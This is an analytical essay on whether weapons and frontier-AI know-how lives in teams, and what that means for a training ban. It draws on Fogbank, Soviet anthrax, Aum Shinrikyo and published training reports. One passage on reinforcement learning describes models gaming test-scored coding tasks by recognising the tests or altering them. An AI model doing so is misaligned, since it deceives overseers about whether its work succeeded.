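NNSA recognised the danger from the start. It planned to build a new plant by March 2005, leaving two years to relearn the process. Meanwhile, it would practise in the pilot plant and consider an easier material as a substitute. It carried out all three parts badly. The pilot plant ran from 2000 to 2003, then went unfunded until 2004 because the money went to other weapons. The new plant opened about a year late, partly because NNSA and the contractor disagreed over safety rules. NNSA dropped the substitute early on, partly because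 it was confident that it could make Fogbank again. Yet NNSA had itself warned, in a review of an earlier warhead, that assumptions like "we did it before so we can do it again" are often wrong.

In March 2007 NNSA found problems in the final batches. An emergency effort across the laboratories and factories failed to fix them in time, so the first refurbished warhead, due in September 2007, was a year late. NNSA spent $69 million as a result: $22 million on the production problems, $23 million on developing the substitute after all, and $24 million on keeping the assembly plant on standby.

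Sources disagree about how much of this was due to lost know-how. In answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denied that it had forgotten the recipe but admitted that the departure of experienced staff had complicated the work. The agency had a reputation to protect, but its denial is compatible with lost know-how, since an organisation can own a recipe and no longer be able to follow it. The Center, an advocacy group, argued that GAO had found bad management, not a lack of expertise. GAO notes that the late opening of the plant matches the delay to the warhead almost exactly. But the late opening did so much harm because the staff needed those two years to relearn the process, so poor management and lost skill made each other worse.

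A Los Alamos journal article, *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained* (2009), explains the bad batches. One of the original ingredients contained an impurity that the process needed, and modern cleaning removed it. The people who made Fogbank in the 1980s did not know that the impurity mattered, so they could not have written it down or told a successor. The impurity resembles the short wire in the laser that Collins studied. Somebody running a plant continuously would at least have had a good batch from the previous month to compare with a bad one.

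*Curating the Stockpile*, a post by the disarmament group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, concludes from the article that production had only needed some emphasis. That is a little too optimistic, because the emergency effort of 2007 provided emphasis and still missed its deadline. But NNSA was making usable Fogbank by spring 2008, about a year after it had found the fault. Computer models had also improved enough since 2001 to make the substitute a realistic option, so better explicit knowledge had started to make up for the lost craft. NNSA recovered the skill fairly quickly once it tried in earnest, after a gap of more than a decade, but it had ample funding, a pilot plant and the support of the national laboratories, much more than a newcomer would have had.

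### Unmaking a weapons complex

Fogbank came back because nearly everything around it still existed. Ritchie considers what would happen if those surroundings disappeared too, treating a weapons complex as a system of materials, competencies, institutions and shared meanings (the reasons people have for thinking the weapons necessary or legitimate). Each element tends to sustain the others. If only the links between them break, the elements can lie dormant until somebody reconnects them. Restoring the system becomes really difficult when the elements themselves disintegrate.

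He borrows a distinction between weak and strong decline. In weak decline, people stop making or using a technology, but the rest of the system remains and they can restart fairly easily. In strong decline, the materials are gone and the people with the skills have left, which amounts to uninvention.

In Ritchie's account, the American nuclear weapons complex began to decline in the 1990s, though nobody had decided to disarm. The Soviet threat, the main reason for the arsenal, had disappeared. Senior officials lost interest, and officers had less incentive to make a career in nuclear weapons. The closure of one plant, Rocky Flats in Colorado, ended production of a warhead, and officials thought that moving its work elsewhere would take at least 12 years. Congress and the executive branch intervened to stop the decline. Ritchie infers that a country that had given up its weapons would find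 it hard to keep the skill in reserve, because it would lack the money and the motive.

He doesn't claim that disarmament could be strictly irreversible. A state that made rearmament a national priority, whatever the cost, would probably succeed. Some experienced people would remain for a time, and a civilian nuclear industry might remain too. Rebuilding a simple bomb for delivery by aircraft would be much easier than rebuilding a missile warhead.

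A ban on frontier AI training that left smaller models legal would probably erode know-how only slightly, especially since demand for better models would continue. Ritchie's argument implies that know-how would stay usable for a long time in those conditions, so restrictions on experts could not rely on skills fading and would have to work by keeping people away from a prohibited project.

### Biological weapons

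In the nuclear cases, a shortage of fissile material often makes a shortage of skill hard to detect. This is less of a problem with biological weapons, because a laboratory can grow the organisms they use. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), and Kathleen Vogel, in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), both argue that Western assessments concentrated on equipment, cultures and published science, and paid too little attention to how hard it is to make these work.

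The Soviet Union had the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of employees. Its military scientists had already developed an anthrax weapon, and in the early 1980s the authorities assigned its production to a new plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The plant received written procedures and experienced staff from the military sites, but still took several years to succeed because it had to adapt the process to new equipment and a larger scale. Secrecy rules that kept people in different parts of the programme from talking freely to each other made learning harder. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley concludes that a weapons programme's success depends on whether its managers let people share what they know, and that hiding a programme tends to prevent this.

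The transfer to Stepnogorsk took years, but companies often need years to move an ordinary industrial process to a new factory, and the plant did eventually succeed. The case shows that documents and a group of experts did not make the transfer quick, but it does not show how much longer the plant would have taken without them.

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had tried biological weapons first. It had money, premises and scientifically trained members, including a former biology graduate student from Kyoto University. In 1993 members sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo, but no one is known to have fallen ill. Scientists later identified the strain as one that vets use for vaccine. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley blames the sect's failures on a lack of hands-on experience, and on secrecy and personal loyalty to the leader,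 which discouraged members from pooling knowledge or admitting mistakes. The case is less informative about know-how because the strain was harmless, so better skills in growing or spraying it would not have helped.

The sect's sarin complicates the argument. A single trained chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, made it in the laboratory, and the subway attack killed more than a dozen people. The sect also built a plant to make sarin on an industrial scale, but it never worked as planned. One capable person was enough to make a small quantity, while industrial production needed skills the sect did not have.

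### What one person can take away

The evidence favours working teams as the main holders of this know-how. "Organisation" is slightly too broad, since the American weapons complex survived but lost the skill of making Fogbank because the people and the plant had gone. Dennis includes "institutions capable of building and managing" large construction projects in his list of what a bomb requires, and a state can't acquire an institution by hiring one of its employees.

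A lone defector should therefore help a rogue developer less than her fame or salary would suggest, because she would bring only her own part of the skill to colleagues who had never worked with her. This fits the experience of Britain, which had more than twenty Los Alamos veterans and still struggled with manufacture.

A single person can still matter in two cases. A defector can carry trade secrets, which can be useful without a team. A developer may also lack only one skill, and a specialist who has it could save the developer a great deal of time. The same specialist might be nearly useless to a small group starting from nothing but very valuable to a state with a good laboratory, which counts against the hope that controls on people would work best against the strongest opponents.

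Restricting a few stars looks just as unpromising under this argument. If a ban stopped a laboratory's ten best-known researchers from working, their colleagues would still have the code and the records and would still know how to work together, though they would probably be slower for a while. Transactional knowledge may also be concentrated in people who are not famous, such as the engineer everybody asks when two groups' work doesn't fit together. Governments that chose whom to watch from prizes and published papers could easily miss them.

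Weapons programmes involve factories, dangerous materials and dozens of trades. Training an AI model involves far fewer of these, and most of the work is software that people can copy exactly, so a smaller group might carry a larger share of what a new project needs. If so, one person leaving matters less than several colleagues with complementary skills leaving together, as people who know each other's work sometimes do to found a company.

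## What does frontier training require that published papers do not supply?

A computer can copy almost everything that goes into training a model, including the code, the settings and the data. Anyone can download complete training software. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, compares four free packages, two of which developers have already used for large models such as BLOOM and Kimi K2. Yet people who train models complain that papers leave out much of the work. Lewis Tunstall, who helped write the playbook, wrote in a lecture abstract, *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, that most of the decisions that matter never reach the final paper. The playbook tries to supply them.

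The playbook follows SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights that the company trained on 384 chips for nearly a month. Its main run took about 2 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, while Meta had used about 190 times as many for its largest Llama 3 model the year before. The playbook is therefore good evidence of what a competent team has to work out for itself, but weaker evidence of what happens on tens of thousands of chips.

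### Choosing the data

Developers start with far more text than they want, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta cut it down. Its engineers removed duplicate pages, then near-duplicate documents, then any line that appeared more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents. They used an earlier model, Llama 2, to assess samples of what remained, and trained small, fast classifiers on the results. About half of the final mix was general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17 per cent code and 8 per cent multilingual text.

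A reader can copy these rules, but they came from trials that sometimes contradicted common sense. Meta's staff read samples and saw that deleting repeated lines also removed a good deal of high-quality text, but they kept the rule because experiments showed that it made the models much better. Hugging Face warns that scientific papers, which one might expect to be ideal, can make small models worse because their style is so narrow. Its team also followed published advice to make code a quarter of the data, but cut the share to a tenth after scores on English tests fell.

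On earlier projects, the team had tried automatic methods for choosing the data proportions. These methods mostly favored whatever data was plentiful, and did no better than careful manual trials. The team now runs manual trials at the size of the final model, because a small model may have trouble learning several languages that a larger one would learn easily. A published mix is therefore most useful for a model of similar size and purpose.

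Little of this depends on a feel for good data that can't be put into words. Experience helps developers decide which data mixes to try, but they choose among them by experiment, so a newcomer with spare compute can make up for poor instincts by running more experiments. A developer hiding from a ban may not have spare compute, and would then need good instincts more.

### Extrapolating from small models

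One thing developers have to settle from small trials is how large the real model should be. The compute for a training run is roughly

C = 6 × N × D

operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. For the largest Llama 3 model, 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵. The same budget would have paid for a bigger model that read less text or a smaller one that read more, and Meta had to choose before spending it.

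Meta's engineers trained models of between 40 million and 16 billion weights, using up to 10²² operations, and found the best balance between model size and amount of text at each level of computation. They assumed that the best amount of text rises as a power of the computation, and estimated that power at 0.53. With a hundredfold increase in computation, the text should therefore grow about 11.5-fold and the model about 8.7-fold. They then applied this rule, which researchers call a scaling law, to the real training run, which had 3,800 times the computation of their largest trial, and estimated the best size at 402 billion weights. Meta found its forecasts of test scores quite accurate, and small errors did little harm because performance changes slowly near the best balance.

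However, published scaling laws can be wrong. The first widely used ones encouraged OpenAI to train GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens. According to Hugging Face, a later correction put the right figure at 3.7 trillion tokens.

Scaling laws also don't tell researchers which new ideas to test. Hugging Face recommends starting from a design that already works and changing it only when a test shows that the change helps. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot started this way when it based Kimi K2 on another Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3. Researchers who start from a published design benefit from years of other people's successful tests, but it is harder for them to learn from the failures. In trials with 1 billion weights, the SmolLM3 team found that two newer algorithms for adjusting the weights could beat the standard one. At 3 billion weights, the newer algorithms broke down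 more often, and the team chose the standard one. A software fault may have caused the breakdowns, but nobody has confirmed this.

DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final run at $5.576 million and noted that this excluded earlier research and experiments. In *When the Commons Disappears*, an essay in favour of open research, Talisman calls the omission deliberate concealment, which seems unfair given that DeepSeek pointed it out. A rival would still learn a great deal from the earlier experiments, because they would show which plausible ideas to skip.

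### Learning rates and starting weights

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. A rate that is too low wastes compute, while one that is too high makes the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts, rise sharply and perhaps never recover. Hugging Face tried four rates on a model with 1 billion weights. The highest, 500 times the lowest, failed almost immediately, and the lowest learnt slowly. The two in between were a factor of ten apart and did about equally well, so a newcomer doesn't need a precise value. For SmolLM3 itself, 0.0003 did slightly better than 0.0002 in short trials, but those trials could not settle the choice, and the team used 0.0002 because the higher rate was riskier in a long run.

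Much of the remaining tuning can now be done by calculation. DeepSeek trained many small models and fitted curves that predict a good learning rate from the compute budget. Another method, μP (maximal update parameterization), lets researchers tune a small model and convert the settings for a large one. The survey *How Hard Is It to Train a Large Language Model* describes tuning as an engineering discipline that was once pure trial and error, though the theory still has gaps.

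Reports often give a setting without the reason for it. Developers lower the learning rate as training proceeds, and DeepSeek published the schedule it used for V3. The rate stays constant for the first 67 per cent of training, falls smoothly until 97 per cent, stays constant again briefly and then drops a final time. Hugging Face points out that DeepSeek included no experiments comparing this schedule with others. Another developer can copy the schedule exactly but won't know whether to change it for a different model.

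The SmolLM3 team's most expensive surprise was a mistake in the starting weights. The model did not fit on one chip, so the software split each layer between two. It mistakenly gave both halves the same random seed, the number from which a computer generates the random starting weights, so the halves started with correlated weights. Training looked normal for two days. At about a trillion tokens, tests showed the model doing worse than its predecessor had at the same stage, although it was larger and had better data.

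The team suspected the splitting because it was one of the few things they had not tested separately. They confirmed the fault on a smaller model and fixed it within a day by adding each chip's number to the seed. Textbooks explain that the weights should start out random, but the team discovered that their software was doing this badly only because they had scores from an earlier run and had already tested nearly everything else.

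### Keeping thousands of chips working

The chips training a model usually work in step, so one failure stops them all. Developers have occasionally published complete logbooks of these failures, but *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which covers a family of models from a much smaller project, describes such openness as rare. The best-known logbook is Meta's for OPT-175B, an earlier model trained on 992 chips.

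Summaries of that log give different interruption rates. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports over 40 interruptions in one two-week period, or nearly three a day. *How Hard Is It to Train a Large Language Model* reports at least 35 manual restarts for hardware failures over about two months, or one every 1.7 days, and more than 100 replaced servers. The first count includes causes other than hardware, and two bad weeks may not represent the whole run.

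Llama 3's training run on 16,384 chips stopped 466 times in 54 days. Meta had not planned 419 of those stoppages, or one every 186 minutes. OPT stopped fewer times in total but about as often per chip, so the hardware had not obviously become more reliable. But Meta had automated much of the recovery, and Llama 3 spent over 90 per cent of its time training.

Other teams made the same improvement quickly. According to *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), developers at one Chinese-run cluster restarted every interrupted job by hand in March and April, and lost a lot of work each time. When they trained a larger model a month later, they saved progress more often and improved the software, and the run was visibly steadier.

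Training on more chips brings new problems. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's experience since Llama 3. On about 32,000 chips, a run spent 95 to 97 per cent of its time training. On 100,000 chips, something failed every 18 minutes and a restart took 10 minutes, so the run spent only 44 per cent of its time training. The engineers therefore divided the chips into groups that could fail and restart separately, which cut the stall to 3 minutes and raised the share of time spent training to 80 per cent.

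They also built a tool that finds the server responsible when a run hangs. In a test with about 1,500 deliberate failures, it identified the right server 97.8 per cent of the time. Meta has published how both systems work. A follower would still have to build them, but would know that they can work and roughly how well, much as the countries that followed the United States knew that an atomic bomb could work.

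Hugging Face has already done much of the experimenting at smaller scale. It ran more than 4,000 experiments on up to 512 chips to find out how best to divide a model among them, and published the results for free, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face explains how train large AI models in the "Ultra-Scale Playbook"*.

### How often to save

When a training run stops, it restarts from its latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state. Saving more often takes more time but reduces the work lost in each failure. Engineers can use a formula to choose the interval between saves instead of relying on experience.

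Suppose that training pauses for S minutes at each save, that failures come every M minutes on average, and that engineers save every T minutes. Saving takes about S/T of the time. A failure strikes on average halfway between two saves and destroys T/2 minutes of work, so failures cost about T/(2M) of the time. The total loss is

S/T + T/(2M)

which is smallest when the two parts are equal, at

T = √(2 × S × M).

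With a one-minute save and Llama 3's failure every 186 minutes, T is the square root of 372, or about 19 minutes.

| Minutes between saves | Time lost to saving | Time lost to failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.0% | 1.3% | 21.3% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 2.7% | 12.7% |
| 19 | 5.3% | 5.1% | 10.4% |
| 60 | 1.7% | 16.1% | 17.8% |
| 120 | 0.8% | 32.3% | 33.1% |

Young derived the formula in 1974, long before large language models (*Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, 2024). Daly later refined it to account for recovery time (*Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction*, 2013). Engineers still use it, for example in *Leto* (2026), which compares ways of recovering from failures.

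Teams don't always look up Young's rule. In *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the developers of Ling-1T, a model with a trillion weights, present a rule they say they devised themselves. It is algebraically the same as Young's, and they set their checkpoint interval at 48 minutes. Deriving the rule took them a few lines of algebra, so losing every expert who knew it would not have delayed them much.

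*From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a run on 504 chips whose engineers saved checkpoints about a third as often as the formula recommends in two phases of training. When they shortened the interval to 81.5 minutes in a later phase, the total time lost to saving and failures fell to 1.82 per cent, close to the theoretical best of 1.72 per cent. Because the cluster failed only every 56 hours, ignoring the formula had wasted very little time.

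The formula still leaves engineers with the problem of making each save faster. *GoCkpt* (2025) argues that the overhead of each save is the real bottleneck. In *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), Meta's engineers calculated that a run on about 12,000 chips could spend 90 per cent of its time training only if each save took around 10 seconds instead of the five minutes they had assumed, or if failures became much rarer. Engineers have to design storage, networks and software to save that quickly. Checkpoints can also be lost through mistakes that no formula would prevent. On the final day of one of Hugging Face's early runs, a command left over from old tests deleted every checkpoint, though a copy from the day before limited the loss to one day's training.

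### Errors that no alarm reports

The checkpoint formula assumes that engineers notice a failure almost at once. But a chip can produce wrong answers without reporting a fault, a problem called silent data corruption. By the time anyone notices, the latest checkpoint may already be corrupted. Meta blamed silent data corruption for six of the interruptions in Llama 3's training. Google estimated that it happened every week or two during Gemini training, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026).

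Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors and silent corruption to seven servers, and each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion had suddenly jumped to enormous values, so the engineers worked out which server had held those weights and ran diagnostics on it. Later they wrote a tool that repeats the same few training steps on a single server with every source of randomness switched off. A healthy machine gives identical results each time, so any difference indicates a fault. Like the short wire in Collins's lasers, this method can be explained in a sentence once somebody has worked it out.

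Other faults show up first as a spike in the loss. A monitoring system at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, looks for fivefold jumps in the loss or in the size of the corrections to the weights. Over three months on 9,600 chips, it found 5,948 failures that had given no explicit signal. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) points out that by the time the loss jumps, the fault has already begun to corrupt the training.

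A spike in the loss may also come from bad data, a software bug or the model's own instability, and people need experience to tell these apart. When the SmolLM3 team replaced the software that feeds text to the chips, the loss curve became noisier. The team remembered a bug from a few years earlier, in which their code had shuffled the documents but not the passages within a batch, and this led them to a similar flaw in the new software. The flaw allowed one long, poor-quality file of code to fill an entire batch.

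This comes closer to Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge than anything else in the playbook. The story is now published, but a reader still has to recognise the same pattern in a different curve. Hugging Face admits that nobody fully understands these instabilities.

### Tasks that models do not game

For Llama 3, Meta avoided the more elaborate forms of reinforcement learning because they tended to be unstable and hard to scale. The algorithms have become easier to get. DeepSeek published one called GRPO in February 2024, and Talisman reports that Hugging Face has added it to a free software library. She also reports that the reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, cost $294,000. That is cheap for anyone who already has a strong pretrained model, and DeepSeek's are free to download.

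The tasks and the scoring are harder to copy. If a programming task counts as solved when a set of tests passes, a model can get full marks by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers, or by altering the tests if it can reach them. Training will reinforce this cheating as readily as an honest solution. Someone has to foresee the loophole, or read enough of the model's attempts to spot it, and then close it without making the task useless. A check that worked with one model may fail with a more capable one.

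A competitor could steal a finished set of tasks, since it is only a collection of files, but would still need people who can write new ones. Automatic scores can also miss ordinary faults. Hugging Face's team found that trying the model out caught bugs their measurements had missed.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, discussed this kind of training in March 2025 at *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an event held by the American think tank CFR. Developers had so far applied it mostly to mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer. He didn't expect extending it to many other tasks to be very difficult. But he also named three things most likely to halt progress, and one was that getting this training right might involve more than people thought.

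### When to start again

The SmolLM3 team abandoned its run after about a trillion of the planned 11 trillion tokens. If they had continued, they would probably have spent almost twice as much as they did on the previous model without improving on it. The decision was fairly easy because they knew the cause of the problem, could not repair the starting weights partway through, and had used only a tenth of the budget.

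Many faults don't justify restarting a training run from scratch. When the loss spiked while Google was training its PaLM model, engineers could skip the batch of data where it happened, adjust the learning rate or go back to an earlier checkpoint. Hugging Face advises choosing a response based on how serious the fault is and what caused it, but a team often has to decide before it knows the cause, while thousands of chips are running. The weapons designers made a similar judgement when they decided whether a scratched component was still good enough.

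People get better at training models by doing it. Hugging Face thinks that a team that trains a model every quarter will improve much faster than one that trains a model every year. If a ban still allowed small models, people would mainly lose practice with the problems that arise only at around 100,000 chips.

### Why the reports got thinner

Leading American laboratories used to publish much more. Talisman traces the change through OpenAI's reports. In 2020 the company disclosed GPT-3's size, the compute used to train it and the make-up of its data, but in March 2023 it disclosed none of these for GPT-4, citing competition and safety. The day after the GPT-4 report came out, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told a reporter that "training data is technology".

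Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That’s a problem for innovation*, reported that top firms were asking employees to keep their results secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers altogether. Anthropic said it would publish all its safety research but hold back findings about capabilities.

Several Chinese laboratories, by contrast, published their methods. DeepSeek fully explained the memory-saving design of its V2 model, and later how it had trained V3 with faster, less precise arithmetic. Moonshot published a new training algorithm with Kimi K2 in July 2025, and other laboratories were using it within months, according to Talisman. She quotes Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI as saying that such reports are "de-risking ideas for their peer companies". Evidence that a method works is more useful to a newcomer than the recipe alone, because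 it saves some of the failed experiments.

American firms also still publish some research. Talisman writes that Meta tightened its publishing rules in 2025, but Meta's paper on training with 100,000 chips came out the following year. Firms seem more willing to explain how they keep chips running than what data they train on.

### Secrets of a few lines

At the same CFR event, Amodei warned about industrial espionage and said that some of the industry's algorithmic secrets are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He gave no example, and he had a reason to make the secrets sound valuable because he was asking the government for help with security. But the claim is plausible. The repair to SmolLM3's random seeds is only a few lines long, and without it the team would have wasted most of a month on 384 chips. At a frontier laboratory, a good learning-rate schedule or data filter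 might sum up thousands of experiments in a line or two.

Whoever receives such a secret doesn't have to repeat the experiments behind it, and can test it on a small model instead of trusting the source. Unlike the skill of making Fogbank, the secret doesn't fade if nobody uses it. But it can suddenly lose its value if a rival finds the same thing and publishes it, which is a real risk while several capable laboratories are still publishing.

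Restrictions on where people work would mainly affect access to skills such as recognising a familiar fault in a noisy training curve or deciding whether to abandon a run, because a team needs the experienced person when the trouble happens. But that person could help remotely. Several of the British laser builders got their answers by telephone, and a rogue developer could do the same if a ban covered employment but not advice.

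## How many people hold the know-how of frontier training?

Nobody seems to have counted the people who know how to train frontier models. The usual estimate is a few hundred, and the best-known figure began as a remark about recruitment. If the usual estimate were right, a government could in principle list them all by name, as the United States might once have listed its fifty or so weapons designers.

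### Where the number comes from

In March 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that Databricks, which sells data storage and management software, could easily find ordinary software engineers but had trouble finding people who had trained large language models from scratch or could help with stubborn problems such as hallucinations (false statements that models present as fact). The Journal paraphrased Naveen Rao, then the company's head of generative AI, as thinking that "only a couple of hundred people out there" might qualify. Slashdot's *The AI Boom is Sending Silicon Valley's Talent Wars To New Extremes* (2024) reproduces the passage.

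The wording changed as others repeated it. The following week Sloan (2024), in *‘Craziest talent war I’ve ever seen’*, summarised the remark for Fortune and added "in the world". Blaze Media's *Just hundreds of people control Earth's future. What do they want?*, an opinion piece, later quoted Sloan's phrase as Rao's own words. Then Mealha (2026), in *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes*, wrote in Euronews, without giving a source, that perhaps only a few hundred people could build frontier systems at scale.

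Rao had been talking about candidates for jobs like those at his own company, some of whom might have been good at fixing hallucinations without ever having worked on a frontier model. Nine months later, in The Verge's *The AI talent wars are just getting started* (2024), he accepted a looser figure, agreeing with the interviewer that fewer than 1,000 researchers could build a new frontier model. He also said that scaling up a model takes "infrastructure talent", the people who build the software and cloud systems underneath it, but that he didn't really consider them AI talent. Any count of researchers therefore leaves out many of the people who keep thousands of chips working.

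Other people in the industry have given very different numbers. In 2025, eight sources involved in recruiting gave Reuters estimates of the number of elite researchers that ranged from a few dozen to around a thousand, according to the Gulf Times version of the article. In a television interview that August, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he thought the pool was much bigger than people assumed (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*).

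| Who gave the figure | When | How many | Whom they were counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao, to the Wall Street Journal | March 2024 | A couple of hundred | People qualified for the hardest AI jobs |
| Rao, agreeing with an interviewer | December 2024 | Under 1,000 | Researchers able to build a new frontier model |
| Eight sources, to Reuters | 2025 | A few dozen to around 1,000 | Researchers whose work can make or break a model |
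| Altman, on CNBC | August 2025 | Many thousands a company could find, and perhaps hundreds of thousands in all | People capable of the discoveries that might lead to superintelligence |

Every number in the table is a guess, and nobody explained how they reached theirs. The people guessing also had a stake in the answer. Rao was recruiting, and he had already benefited from the scarcity of experts when he sold his last start-up to Databricks for $1.3 billion. Altman had tweeted in late 2023 about researchers who were worth 10,000 ordinary engineers, but by August 2025 Meta was making very large offers to his staff, which gave him a reason to suggest that other people could do the work.

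Rao and Altman may both be roughly right, because Rao was counting people who had already done something very like the job, while Altman was counting people with the ability to do it. How much the difference matters depends on how long it takes capable people to gain that experience.

### Who gets credit for a model

Author lists are better evidence than recruiters' impressions because somebody has to decide whose name goes on them. Zegart and Johnston (2025) went through the five papers DeepSeek released between January 2024 and January 2025 in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a study for the Hoover Institution, an American research centre. They also counted the names on OpenAI's safety report on its reasoning model o1. The figure for Meta's first LLaMA model comes from Blaze Media.

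| Model | People credited | Narrower group that the developer marked out |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (Meta) | 14 | None given |
| DeepSeek LLM | 86 | None given |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 156 | 105 in research and engineering |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 39 | 4 core contributors |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 197 | 148 in research and engineering |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 194 | 18 core contributors |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 265 | None given |

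For V3, the remaining names were 30 people in data annotation, 17 in business and compliance, and two who had a second role besides research and engineering. A count of people with key know-how can reasonably leave out the business staff. The annotators are harder to exclude, because competitors can't easily copy good tasks and examples. It's unclear from DeepSeek's label whether these 30 people designed such material or only checked it.

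R1's 18 core contributors started from V3's finished weights, so they depended on the work of about 150 engineers and researchers. "Core" also doesn't necessarily mean hard to replace, since a company may use the word for whoever put in the most hours on a particular project.

Zegart and Johnston also found 31 people named on all five papers, and call them the Key Team. This is probably the closest thing in the public record to a list of the people who hold one developer's know-how, since they were there for every model and nearly all worked in research and engineering. But the list selects for tenure, so it includes the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and would leave out a brilliant engineer who joined in the spring of 2024.

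The evidence on American laboratories is thinner. Zegart and Johnston's comparison treats OpenAI's 265 names as a single group, and the names come from a safety report, which may credit a different mix of people than a paper on training methods would. A company that fears losing staff also has little reason to reveal which of them matter most. The lists cannot show whether American laboratories need more people than Chinese ones.

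The DeepSeek counts do help explain why the guesses differ so much. If ten developers in the world work at or near the frontier and all resemble DeepSeek, 31 key holders each gives a total of 310, close to the popular figure of "a few hundred". With 148 each, the total is 1,480, almost 50% above the top of the Reuters range. Both the number of developers and their resemblance to DeepSeek are assumptions, and the largest American companies may well employ more people than DeepSeek. "A few hundred" is a reasonable guess at the number of people at the centre of these projects, but it is too low for everyone whose skill goes into them.

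### Where DeepSeek's people learnt

DeepSeek also helps test whether people need to have worked beside American experts. Of the 223 people credited on its five papers, Zegart and Johnston found career histories for 201. More than half, 111, had trained and worked only at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, and 31 of them had spent just one year in the United States. Key Team members were slightly more likely to have spent time abroad. Half of the 28 with known careers had done so, eight of them in the United States.

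The American institutions on the study's list are mostly universities. The list includes Google, with one author, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. Few of the people who built V3 and R1 therefore seem to have learnt frontier training at the American companies that led the field.

Zegart and Johnston took these career histories from OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications, and the list of American institutions also includes a cancer centre, a children's hospital and the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen. Some of those entries probably belong to other researchers with the same names. Such mistakes would tend to make the staff look more international than they were, so the true share who never left China may be higher than 55 per cent. But the catalogue might have no record of someone's two years at an American laboratory that discouraged publishing.

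Even with those errors, the study is a problem for any plan that relies on restricting experts in one country. The United States could not have stopped DeepSeek's 111 staff trained in China from teaching their colleagues, because it had no authority over them. China could restrict them if it joined a ban. The study also cannot show that DeepSeek learnt without help, since its engineers could read American papers and use American models from Hangzhou.

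### What the pay offers are evidence of

Companies have been paying as though very few people could do the work. The Gulf Times article reports that top OpenAI researchers regularly received more than $10 million a year and that Google DeepMind had offered packages of $20 million. By comparison, top engineers at large technology companies averaged about $542,000 in salary and shares. Altman said that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports Meta pay packages of up to $300 million over four years.

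Offers like these are strong evidence that employers see large differences between the best researchers and the rest, and that they can't quickly hire equivalents. They are weaker evidence about how many people could train a frontier model. Pay depends on how much money a small improvement is worth, and companies now spend so much on chips that small improvements are extremely valuable. If a company spends $5 billion a year on compute, a researcher who makes it 2 per cent more efficient saves $100 million. The company could sensibly pay her a very large sum even if the next candidate would have managed 1 per cent.

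Rao told The Verge, for example, that a programmer from one of his earlier companies had moved to OpenAI, where every answer from its models ran through the programmer's code, saving $4 billion. Without him, OpenAI would presumably still have had working models but paid more to run them. A rogue developer short of chips might badly need such a person, but one with chips to spare could tolerate less efficient code.

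Rao also compared the search for top researchers to looking for LeBron James, the basketball player. The comparison supports a different conclusion from the one he drew. A team may need James to win a championship, but many thousands of people can play basketball well. A developer that defies a ban only has to reach whatever level the ban prohibits, not beat the best laboratories.

Employers also pay for things other than skill. A company may hire someone to learn a rival's secrets, to keep that person from working for a rival, or to attract other recruits with a famous name. Fortune (2025) reported that Google DeepMind was holding some researchers to clauses that kept them from joining competitors for six to 12 months, on full salary and with no work to do. That makes more sense if much of what they know loses its value to a competitor within about a year than if the company is mainly worried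 about judgement that takes a decade to build.

Money alone doesn't always recruit experts. Noam Brown, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, told Reuters that OpenAI's offer was not his best financially. He took it because the company would put people and compute behind the work he cared about. A covert project would struggle to offer the same support, even with government funding.

### What leavers take with them

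Start-ups are evidence that know-how spreads, because their founders take it with them from the companies where they learned it. Former OpenAI executives founded Anthropic, which has trained its own frontier models. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, left in May 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence a month later. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, recruited 20 OpenAI employees before she announced Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025, and within months the company had about 60 people. Several researchers who co-wrote Meta's LLaMA paper helped start the French company Mistral.

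The move of Murati's 20 colleagues matters more than her own, because people who already know each other's work can bring a team's skill with them. Many of the 20 may not have been stars, so a list of star researchers could have missed them.

However, a start-up's valuation is weak evidence of what its staff can do. Investors in Safe Superintelligence were betting on what its founders might achieve. The company had raised more than $1 billion by late 2025, and Mealha gives its valuation that year as about $32 billion, but it had not released a commercial product by May 2026.

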